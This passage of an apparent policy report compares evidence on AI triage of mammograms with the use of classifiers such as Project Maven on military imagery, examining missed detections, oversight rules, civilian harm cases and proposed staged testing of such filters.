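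A programme can stop using the software only if it has enough people to read the exams without it. If the MASAI clinic had gone back to double reading for everyone, its radiologists would have had to do nearly 80% more reads than they did with AI. In Córdoba, they would have had to do 2.7 times as many. A programme that has cut its reading staff to match the lighter workload may therefore have to choose between running software it no longer trusts and delaying women's results.

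## How classifiers sort military imagery and video today

Breast screening software sorts whole exams, each from a woman whose later diagnosis a registry will record. Military imagery is less orderly. One satellite image can cover a town and hold thousands of vehicles, and a drone may film the same road for hours. A classifier searches each image or video frame for the kinds of object it was trained to recognise and marks the ones it finds. It usually doesn't label the rest, but analysts have no particular reason to open an image without marks.

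### From the sensor to the commander

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US armed forces and government. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes how software fits into that work (GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, is intelligence tied to a place). NGA directs satellites around the clock. Software searches the incoming images and sends alerts to analysts, to the people who direct the sensors and to other computer systems. Analysts interpret the findings, and commanders see the result in a report or on a map.

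Something important can drop out at each step.

| Step | What happens | How something can drop out unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Managers choose where satellites and drones look | No sensor covers the right place at the right time |
| Detection | The classifier scores possible objects and keeps those above a cut-off | The object scores too low, or the classifier never learned that type |
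| Delivery | Detections go to a queue, a map or another program | A link fails, or a filter hides some of the detections |
| Analysis | An analyst checks the detections and adds context | The queue is too long, and the items at the bottom stay unopened |
| Decision | A commander acts on a report or map | An empty patch of map looks the same whether the software found nothing or never searched there |

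The last column lists possible failures of any system built this way rather than known faults. The image may remain in an archive after any step but the first, so an analyst with a reason to look could still find the object later.

A missed detection could also affect which images are collected. NGA plans a service that continuously suggests to managers where to point satellites, based on satellite availability, standing needs and current events. If detections feed into those suggestions, an object the classifier misses may be less likely to appear in the next image.

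### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drone video, satellite photos and other intelligence were arriving faster than people could review them. The software was in operational use by early 2018. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* distinguishes two tools that have since come out of the project. NGA Maven analyses imagery and video. Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines many kinds of military data for commanders.

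The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the clearest official description of the routing. According to its October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, which helps commands locate them and "direct analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time". The software therefore flags images for analysts, but neither GAO nor the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) says whether it also ranks the images in a queue, or whether analysts ever check a sample of the unflagged ones.

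NGA acknowledges that it receives more data than its analysts can process, so some imagery must go unseen by a person whatever the software does. It also expects that the volume of geospatial data may triple over five to ten years. To cope with the increase, it is building a system, ASPEN, on a five-year schedule that began in May 2023. ASPEN is meant to monitor known locations for known behaviour and search for unknown behaviour elsewhere. The second task is harder to test because nobody can list in advance everything the software should find.

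Maven Smart System comes later in the path, where detections are combined with other intelligence. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that it can greatly speed up choosing and striking targets. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it a lasting place in the budget. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. With fewer separate systems, more people depend on the same display, and a detection missing from it is less likely to appear elsewhere.

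### Reports that no analyst has touched

NGA also sends out some intelligence products without human involvement. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, told a conference in June 2025 that these products have a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Breaking Defense reports that they circulate at the highest levels of the US government.

The label distinguishes between software interpreting the image and software sending out the product. Automatically sending out an analyst's judgement carries much less risk than automating the judgement itself. NGA would not release the full text of the label, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gives an error rate.

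With these products, a positive finding can reach a commander unchecked, whereas in Córdoba the software's negative findings on mammograms went unchecked. The commander can at least question the finding, and Whitworth said the label was there partly so that readers could ask for more. When the software misses an object, the commander receives no product or label for it.

Whitworth also said that a human may need to "double check" a model's output in targeting, warning of attacks and navigation safety. He was describing good practice, not necessarily a requirement.

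### Published figures

The table lists officials' figures for how much Maven does. The first comes from Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, the second from Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), and the rest from Harper.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% more sensor imagery in a year | During Whitworth's time as director | Imagery that analysts sorted with help from computer vision |
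| 20,000 active users | May 2025 | NGA Maven, through more than 35 military tools |
| About 50,000 users, then more than 100,000 | January and September 2026 | Maven Smart System |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | 2026 | US strikes in Operation Epic Fury, part of the conflict with Iran |

The 40% increase is the closest match to the workload figures from breast screening, but MASAI measured missed cancers as well as reads saved. NGA's figure shows only that analysts handled more imagery, not whether they found a larger or smaller share of what was there. If their total hours stayed the same, they spent about 29% less time on each image. That would do no harm if the software took over only the dull part of the search, but it would be a problem if analysts skipped images they would once have examined.

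The strike figure works out to about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped the military reach that number. The total shows how fast people were making decisions with the system, but not how many targets the software found, since some may have been fixed sites that planners had known about for years. Whitworth also reported that, in exercises, NGA Maven had substantially shortened the time targeting takes.

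NGA makes only a general claim about accuracy. It lists among Maven's achievements improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. This could mean that the models already match people, or that NGA is still working towards it. NGA gives no numbers and does not specify the objects, sensor, weather or people in the comparison. These details matter because software that beats an analyst at spotting aircraft on a clear runway may do much worse with a vehicle under snow or camouflage.

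Unlike the Norwegian archive, these figures don't let a buyer estimate misses, because they leave out how many images contain a target and how many targets score below the cut-off. Targets that both people and software missed are also hard to count without a counterpart to the cancer registry.

NGA has started a pilot programme, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, to set a government standard for how robust and reliable computer-vision models should be. NGA also collects analysts' feedback to improve its models. Analysts can identify false alarms among the objects a model flags, but they can report an object the model missed only if they find it some other way.

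### A vehicle in Barisha

There is little evidence on what happens after a classifier flags something, but one case has become public. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most American surveillance was pointed at the compound, and that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

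The classifier seems to have correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of how reliably software finds vehicles would count this as a success. If Barakat's account is right, the error was in deciding who was inside. The case also shows that a flag can be as consequential as a miss. A false alarm in breast screening usually leads to another test, but this flag came minutes before an attack.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a companion investigation of early military AI in Somalia, reports that civilian harm rose after the technology arrived and finds no evidence that the technology reduced harm. These findings are a useful check on claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but they do not show that the software caused the rise, because the number of strikes, the targets and the rules for attacking them can change over the same period. Both investigations cover much older versions of the software.

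Shabibi mentions Israel's algorithmic decision-support systems and Ukrainian drones as other recent examples of AI in war. Both categories go beyond sorting imagery for analysts, since they include software that recommends targets or steers drones towards them.

### Directive 3000.09 and software that only sorts

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), people who authorise or operate these weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that the directive's procedures are meant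 to ensure that the weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area and allow someone to stop them.

Whether these rules apply to a classifier depends on where it is used. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its software identifies possible targets and cues them to an operator, who selects which ones to attack. The directive would therefore cover a detector built into an armed drone. A program that sorts imagery for analysts is not a weapon system, so the directive does not appear to cover it, even if one of its flags leads to a strike. NGA intends to supply computer-vision models both to its own analysts and for use on autonomous systems, so the directive could cover the same model in one use but not the other.

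Some policy analysts want to close this gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead, because people already use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

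On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so anyone who relies on the directive should check whether the January 2023 version is still in force.

Gallego's letter asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version of the directive sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. Outsiders may find the answer hard to judge. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through its review.

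### Rules for military AI in general

Other rules do apply to software that only sorts data. NSPM-11 calls for testing AI systems for security and reliability, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The Pentagon's Responsible AI policy covers the design, development, deployment and use of its AI systems. It is based on ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020, including reliability, which calls for testing a system in its intended uses throughout its life.

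The Pentagon leaves most of the work to the military services and agencies that use the software. In February 2026 it counted 378 uses of AI across the department. The central office that supports Responsible AI had then filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials told GAO that the office's tasks included building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring.

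The department's 2022 plan for putting the policy into practice contained 64 tasks. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that GAO found 29 were unfinished in April 2026. About 55% were therefore complete, short of the 76% target for the end of the previous fiscal year. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some projects do not closely follow the guidelines. The projects GAO examined included target recognition and software for seeing through camouflage.

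The number of finished tasks is a weak measure of safety because a task can be a policy memo or a training course. GAO found that the Pentagon had no metrics for how well it was implementing Responsible AI. The department's January 2026 AI strategy set new timelines for faster development. It also directed the department to measure how new AI affects military missions. For a classifier that sorts imagery, that measure would have to include missed targets.

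## Whether the medical evidence carries over to military sensor data

In a podcast on Audioboom, Vice Admiral Whitworth, then NGA's director, described computer vision as a way to "triage" imagery for people. Radiologists use the same word, but the mammography trials took place under conditions that armed forces often cannot match. The table compares seven of these conditions.

| Condition | Breast screening | Military imagery and video |
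| --- | --- | --- |
| What people saw before the filter | Radiologists read every exam, usually twice | Analysts watched some feeds closely and never opened much of the rest |
| Prevalence | About 8 cancers per 1,000 women | Unpublished, different for each mission and probably often far lower |
| Later truth | A registry records most missed cancers within a few years | Some targets come to light, for example through an attack, and others never do |
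| Images | The same body part from fixed angles | New terrain, weather, sensors and equipment |
| Opponent | None | Hides, disguises and moves things |
| Second look | The next screening, two or three years later | Perhaps days later for a building, perhaps never for a vehicle |
| Confirmation | More imaging, then a biopsy | Other intelligence, if there is time to check it |

### Footage that nobody was going to watch

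Much of the video that armed forces collect has never been watched. An early article about Project Maven in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that nobody looked at most of the Pentagon's sensor data, although the department had been hiring analysts as fast as it could. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. It also cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's imagery. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts, nearly twice NGA's entire staff, which Whitworth puts at about 16,000 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*.

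The best reason to think that a military filter could do more good than the mammography trials suggest is that it can search video nobody is watching. In Córdoba, the software removed reads that radiologists had been making, and 11 cancers were missed as a result. Searching unwatched video removes no human review, so even if the filter finds only one target in ten, analysts have one more than before, though they also have to spend time on false alarms.

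The medical results support this argument, since most of the extra cancers in MASAI and PRAIM probably came from exams where the software drew attention to something.

Constant human watching is also less reliable than it sounds. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a case in which five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, also wrote a history of Project Maven. In a review of that book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) describes an American raid during which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

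Stories like this show that software can make additional detections, but not how often the screeners saw someone the algorithm had missed. Kraus adds that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage. That is not necessarily a bad record by the standards of breast screening, since 87% of the women recalled in Córdoba did not have cancer. But a recall leads to another test, while a flag on military data may not lead to any further check.

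Whether a filter helps therefore depends on what analysts were doing before it arrived. If they can open the same number of records either way,

**the filter shows them more of what matters if its sensitivity > the share of important records they used to open**

Before AI triage, radiologists opened every breast-screening exam, so a filter could not increase the share of exams that people reviewed. Any gain has to come from better reading of the exams that remain after filtering. If nobody was watching a military sensor feed, any working filter increases the share reviewed, because it started at zero.

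Much military work probably lies in between. Analysts choose what to open using tips, past activity and orders, and if they choose well, they could see most of what matters while leaving most of the footage unopened. To justify a filter, the buyer therefore needs to know what analysts used to open and what they found there, as well as how much footage goes unwatched.

A filter that at first increases the attention given to a feed can later reduce it, because analysts may stop watching once software covers the feed, and commanders may cut staff. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. A staff of 20 could not take over the search if the software failed.

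### A worked example with 100,000 records

Suppose a unit collects 100,000 records a day, each an image or a short clip, and 10 of them matter. Its analysts can open 30,000. A filter clears the other 70,000, and nobody looks at them. The table shows the result for filters of different quality, and for a unit that picks its 30,000 records at random.

| How the unit chooses 30,000 records | Important records that analysts open | Important records lost | Negative predictive value of the rest |
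| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter with 90% sensitivity | 9 | 1 | 99.9986% |
| Filter with 60% sensitivity | 6 | 4 | 99.9943% |
| Random choice | 3 | 7 | 99.9900% |
| Filter with 10% sensitivity | 1 | 9 | 99.9871% |

Both filters have a negative predictive value above 99.99%, although one loses four times as many important records as the other, and random choice also reaches 99.99%.

A sensitivity of 60% is plausible. *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports tests in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. These percentages may not strictly be sensitivities, and the software has changed since the tests.

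If they were, the value of the 60% filter would depend on how many records a unit reviewed without it. Analysts who reviewed all 100,000 records would find about 8 of the 10 that matter, while analysts who opened 30,000 at random would find 2 or 3. With the filter, either group would find about 5 of the 6 it passes, or slightly more if those are the easier ones. The first unit would therefore find about three fewer of the records that matter each day, and the second would find two or three more.

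Low prevalence also makes the remaining work harder. Even with the 90% filter, only 1 in 3,300 of the records that analysts open would be important. That is more than 25 times rarer than cancer among all women screened. Among exams with the highest score in MASAI, 1 in 14 contained cancer, and a rate that high may help readers stay alert. To match it, the filter would have to pass only about 130 of the 100,000 records and still keep all nine important ones.

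Checking the cleared records is harder still. If a random sample covers a fraction *f* of them and the filter has lost four important records, then

**chance of finding none of the four = (1 − *f*)⁴**

The chance of finding none of the four falls to 5% when *f* is 0.53, so someone would have to recheck about 37,000 of the 70,000 cleared records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is more than the analysts can open in a day, and it assumes the rechecker recognises every important record. If the rechecker recognised 84% of them, the number would rise to about 44,000. A rechecker who recognised half of them would fall short of 95% even after rechecking all 70,000, with a 94% chance.

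If the unit found one lost record, it still would not know which filter it had, because the same 37,000 rechecks would have a 53% chance of finding the one record that the 90% filter loses.

Spreading the check over time is more practical. Over ten days, the 60% filter would lose 40 important records among 700,000 cleared ones. A sample of about 51,000, or roughly 5,000 a day, would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 40. But this works only if the filter, the terrain and the enemy's habits stay much the same for ten days.

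### When misses come to light

Armed forces have no equivalent of a cancer registry, but later events expose some misses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes analysts in Iraq who, after a roadside bomb went off, could rewind the video to see who planted it and where they came from. Radiologists do much the same when they review the earlier mammograms of a woman with an interval cancer. If a filter had screened the video, the unit could check whether it had marked the relevant clip as not needing review.

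Forecasts of attacks can also be checked against whether attacks occur. *Raven Sentry Employing AI for Indications and Warnings in Afghanistan* describes a system that predicted which areas were at risk of insurgent attack so that analysts could concentrate on them. This check is imperfect because a good warning can prevent the attack it predicts. If troops reinforce a district and the insurgents call off their attack, a correct forecast looks like a false alarm.

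Attacks also reveal only some kinds of miss. If the filter clears a weapons store that nobody ever uses, the miss may never be discovered. Cancer registries can similarly miss slow-growing tumours, but the problem is milder because most cancers that matter to a patient's health are eventually diagnosed.

Old imagery can fill part of the gap. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that most of NGA's "eureka moments" come well after the original collection, when analysts return to the archive because of a hint from another source. Each of these discoveries could also reveal a filter's mistake if the agency had stored the filter's result with the image. This evidence would take little extra work to collect, but it would cover only the misses for which a hint arrives.

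Manson told The Wire China that Project Maven's team also struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for how well people did without them. Team members argued that the comparison was unfair because algorithms could search areas far too large for any person. That is a reasonable defence of using software on feeds nobody watches, but when people do watch a feed, a unit needs a baseline to tell whether the filter has made things worse.

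### Snow, jungle and an opponent who adapts

Breast screening software can fail when the X-ray machine changes, even though the images still show a breast from the usual angles. Military images vary far more. According to Manson in The Wire China, algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different.

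In Ukraine, the algorithms could not recognise tanks, distinguish those with their turrets blown off or pick out objects in snow. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%, and recovered only after the Americans collected new satellite images and the vendors retrained their software. If 10% was the sensitivity, a filter that cleared 70% of records would have caught fewer targets than one that kept 30% of records at random.

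Retraining took time, and Manson points out that speed matters most in the opening days of a war. At sea, a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking. A Swiss screening programme whose software fails on one scanner can go back to human reading for those exams, but a military unit with a twentieth of the analysts it would need for human review cannot do the same.

A collapse like this is also harder to notice in war. In screening, the share of women with cancer barely changes from week to week, so a sudden fall in the share of flagged exams probably means a fault in the software or the scanner. The share of flagged military records also falls when the enemy withdraws or hides. As a partial remedy, a unit could park some of its own vehicles within view of its sensors and count how many the filter flags. This would reveal problems caused by snow or haze, but it might not show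 how well the filter detects enemy vehicles, which may look different.

Unlike tumours, military targets are often deliberately hidden. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that his agency looks for objects that fill two hundred-thousandths of 1% of the field of view, a figure he had deliberately made imprecise. In an image covering 100 square kilometres, that would be 20 square metres, about the size of a truck. When someone asked him about mobile missile launchers disguised as civilian vehicles, he said that finding relocatable targets in Iraq had been one of the hardest things he had ever done.

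An opponent who learns what a filter overlooks can exploit that. If every important vehicle gets the same effective disguise, a filter that had 90% sensitivity in last year's test could miss all ten of the day's important records, and its negative predictive value would still be 99.986%. The opponent could also set out decoys, so that real targets wait behind false ones in the queue. None of the medical trials measured the effect of deliberate deception.

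Secrecy has a purpose, since publishing a filter's weaknesses would help the people the filter is meant to find. Random checks of cleared records also become more valuable, because an opponent can learn to stay below the filter's cut-off but cannot control which records are sampled.

### A second look and independent confirmation

When a screening programme misses a cancer, the woman will usually have another mammogram in two or three years. The tumour may have grown by then, which makes it more dangerous but also easier to see. Satellites can photograph a military base again within days, although a mobile launcher may have left by then. If the same classifier searches each new image, it will also tend to repeat its mistakes, so ten passes over a well-hidden building are worth much less than ten independent looks.

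A bigger difference is how findings are confirmed. A biopsy provides new evidence because the pathologist examines tissue instead of rereading the same image. The military equivalent would be evidence from a different kind of sensor, an intercepted signal or a person on the ground. Such evidence is often available. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version of Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

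People may not have time to cross-check the algorithm's conclusions. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with them: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Approving a label after looking at the same image is more like giving a second radiology reading after seeing the first than like doing a biopsy. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the system's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models, and that Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. Five thousand targets a day is about one every 17 seconds, although many people share the work.

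The strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab shows what can happen when confirmation fails. On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. This account comes from Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article that relays a Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. According to Chennamkulath (2026), *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the basic problem was that the site had changed and the military had not updated its record of it.

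Nothing in these accounts shows that a classifier had cleared a recent image of the school. The case is relevant because checking a target against an old record cannot correct an error in that record. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, though the US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility. Software could help if it compares each planned target with new images, but if it relies on the same stored record, it will only repeat the error faster.

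Weak confirmation also changes the choice of cut-off. A screening programme can lower the cut-off to miss fewer cancers and accept more recalls, because further tests will clear nearly all the healthy women. Where a flag may lead to a strike without an independent check, a lower cut-off reduces missed targets but puts more bystanders at risk.

### Civilians in the cleared records

A military record may still be important when it shows no target, whereas a screening programme has little further use for a mammogram that shows no cancer. The record could, for example, show children entering a building that is on a target list. A filter built only to find weapons and military vehicles would clear that record, and a test of its sensitivity to targets would count this as correct.

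Suppose another 50 records in the worked example show civilians close to the ten targets. If the filter doesn't account for civilians, it will clear about 70% of those records, or 35, even if it finds every target. The share could be higher, since a quiet street may get a lower score than a busy road.

Signs of civilians can be brief and easy to miss. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* includes a transcript of people watching a group of vehicles on drone video. They had a report of 21 males and no females, and then saw what looked like three women and two children, possibly trying to surrender. One remarked that at every earlier stop the people had all been wearing black. Another suggested that the women and children may never have got out of the car. People can miss civilians without any filter, but a filter could make this more likely by discarding the few seconds in which a child steps out of a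 car.

Software that filters military sensor data can discard a record that changes the meaning of another record, and the people at risk are the ones in the picture. Cancer screening has no close match for this error. Hospital triage software may overlook an emergency it was not designed to detect, but a radiologist still reads the scan, and a missed finding mainly affects that patient.

Supporters of Maven argue that better detection would protect civilians. Kraus quotes a team member who claimed that ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Software could detect a person whom a tired observer misses, but someone has to train it to do so, and the result has to reach the commander before the strike. Kraus also raises the possibility that more efficient targeting will lead to more strikes, which could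 outweigh a lower error rate.

One safeguard would be to treat clearance as temporary. When a place becomes a possible target, the software could retrieve every recent record of it, including the cleared ones, for a person to examine. This requires storage and time, but far less work than watching all the footage. The unit should also separately measure the filter's sensitivity to civilians, using recordings in which reviewers have marked them.

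### How far the objections reach

Medical researchers know how many cancers the software scores below a cut-off because new images resemble earlier ones, patients' diagnoses become known, and nobody is trying to fool the software. In war, all three conditions can fail together, which is a reason to doubt that the medical evidence carries over. A unit may then see fewer flags, less work and an emptier map, which all look like good news, while it has a high miss rate and no way to discover it.

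The medical evidence supports this objection as it applies to the numbers. The Swiss and Swedish tests on different scanners showed that sensitivity may not hold when the X-ray machine changes, so the Norwegian and Spanish figures are not a sound basis for predicting what a filter will miss in drone video.

Medical findings that rest on arithmetic or human behavior are more likely to carry over to military sensor data. Negative predictive value is of little use to a buyer when prevalence is low, whatever the images show. In a backlog, reading flagged items first makes the others wait longer. Radiologists found fewer cancers when software failed to mark them, and there is no obvious reason why image analysts would be immune to this effect. Its size could be quite different, since it varied a lot between medical specialties.

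The objection also does not show that a unit would be better off without a filter. If nobody would otherwise watch the footage, even a mediocre filter may help people find more, as long as they treat the records it clears as unsearched and check its flags before acting on them. But a unit whose people now watch a feed in full needs evidence at least as good as Córdoba's before it uses the software to let them stop, and it will have to produce that evidence itself.

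### Testing a military filter in stages

A military unit could follow much the same sequence as the medical researchers, from stored images to live use.

| Stage | What it would show | What can defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay of fully reviewed recordings | The filter's sensitivity at each cut-off, by terrain, weather and type of object | Too few known targets, or recordings unlike the next conflict |
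| Paired run, in which analysts watch everything while the software runs out of their sight | What people find that the filter clears, and the reverse | Feeds too large to watch in full, and urgent flags that nobody can ignore |
| Random assignment of shifts or feeds | How analysts behave with the filter and whether they find more | Commanders who refuse to leave the choice to chance, and too few events |
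| Random sampling of cleared records for as long as the filter runs | Whether the filter is missing more than expected | Very rare targets, and reviewers who cannot tell what they are looking at |

Recordings suitable for replay tests may be getting easier to find. DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026) describes a large collection of video that developers can now use to train AI. A tester would have to withhold part of such a collection from the developers and have people review all of the withheld footage, including the stretches where software flags nothing. The supplier did not disclose where the footage came from, so the tester would also need to establish which sensors and conditions it covers.

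Full review takes a lot of labor. If 1 record in 10,000 matters, a test with 100 important records needs a million records. Reviewing each one once, at a minute per record, would take about ten person-years. If the filter then kept 90 of the 100 important records, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%.

Adding known targets to the recordings would cut the cost of testing, but it would test only for the kinds of target that people have already found. Poor labels are another danger. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's early volunteer labellers were inconsistent, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images.

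The test should use places and seasons that were not used to train the filter or choose its cut-off. Testing a filter tuned on desert footage with recordings of a snowy forest would probably have revealed the Ukrainian problem before it appeared in the war. Analysts could watch some of the same recordings under normal working conditions to provide the human baseline that Maven lacked.

In a paired run, analysts would watch a whole feed as usual while the software processed it without showing them its results. As in Córdoba, nobody would depend on the filter alone, but records that both the analysts and the software missed would stay undetected.

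In this design, the software may flag an ambush that the analysts have not seen, and that warning cannot wait until the study ends. A separate observer could watch the software's output, record whether the analysts had already reported the ambush, and then pass on the warning at once. A paired run also needs feeds that people can watch in full, and a filter adds least to those. Having people watch randomly chosen hours from many feeds would be a fairer test.

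This stage would randomly assign some shifts to use the filter and others to work as before. Only this stage can show how analysts use the time they save and whether they look less carefully at footage the software has not flagged. Suppose analysts find an average of 8 important records a shift without the filter and 6 with it. If finds arrived independently, the unit would need about 28 shifts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice, because finds come in clusters and a single battle can produce dozens.

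The unit should count wrong identifications and overlooked civilians as well as finds. Otherwise, a team that accepts every flag within seconds could score best. The unit should also clear the queue between shifts, so that flagged records from one shift do not delay unflagged records from another, as may have happened in LungIMPACT.

Commanders may reasonably refuse to randomise during combat. Trials could be run in exercises instead, where the organisers know the location of every vehicle. An opposing team can hide vehicles and set out decoys, and role-players can stand in for civilians. The results will probably be too favourable, because analysts in an exercise expect to find something. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than in everyday work.

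Once the filter is in use, analysts could recheck a random sample of a few thousand cleared records a day, as in the worked example. The unit could also borrow a method from Evans and colleagues that would take less work. It would insert old records with known targets into the live stream and count how many the filter passes on and the analysts report. The unit would need a reliable way to remove these targets before they reached a commander's map, since a false target in a live system could get someone killed.

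The military could run all of these tests in secret, but outsiders could not check them. Kraus reports that the Pentagon has kept Project Maven exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and Shabibi reports that the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Maven's algorithms is still classified. A military filter therefore needs a tester who has the necessary clearance but does not answer to the office that built the filter.

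NGA's accreditation pilot could become part of the answer. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that a model passes through a series of levels. Level one covers documentation, staff certification and the training regimen, level two covers the training data, and level three compares the model's outputs with its inputs. A model could therefore pass two levels before anyone has counted what it misses. A commander who hears that a filter is accredited should ask which level it has reached and whether the testers looked at the records it cleared.
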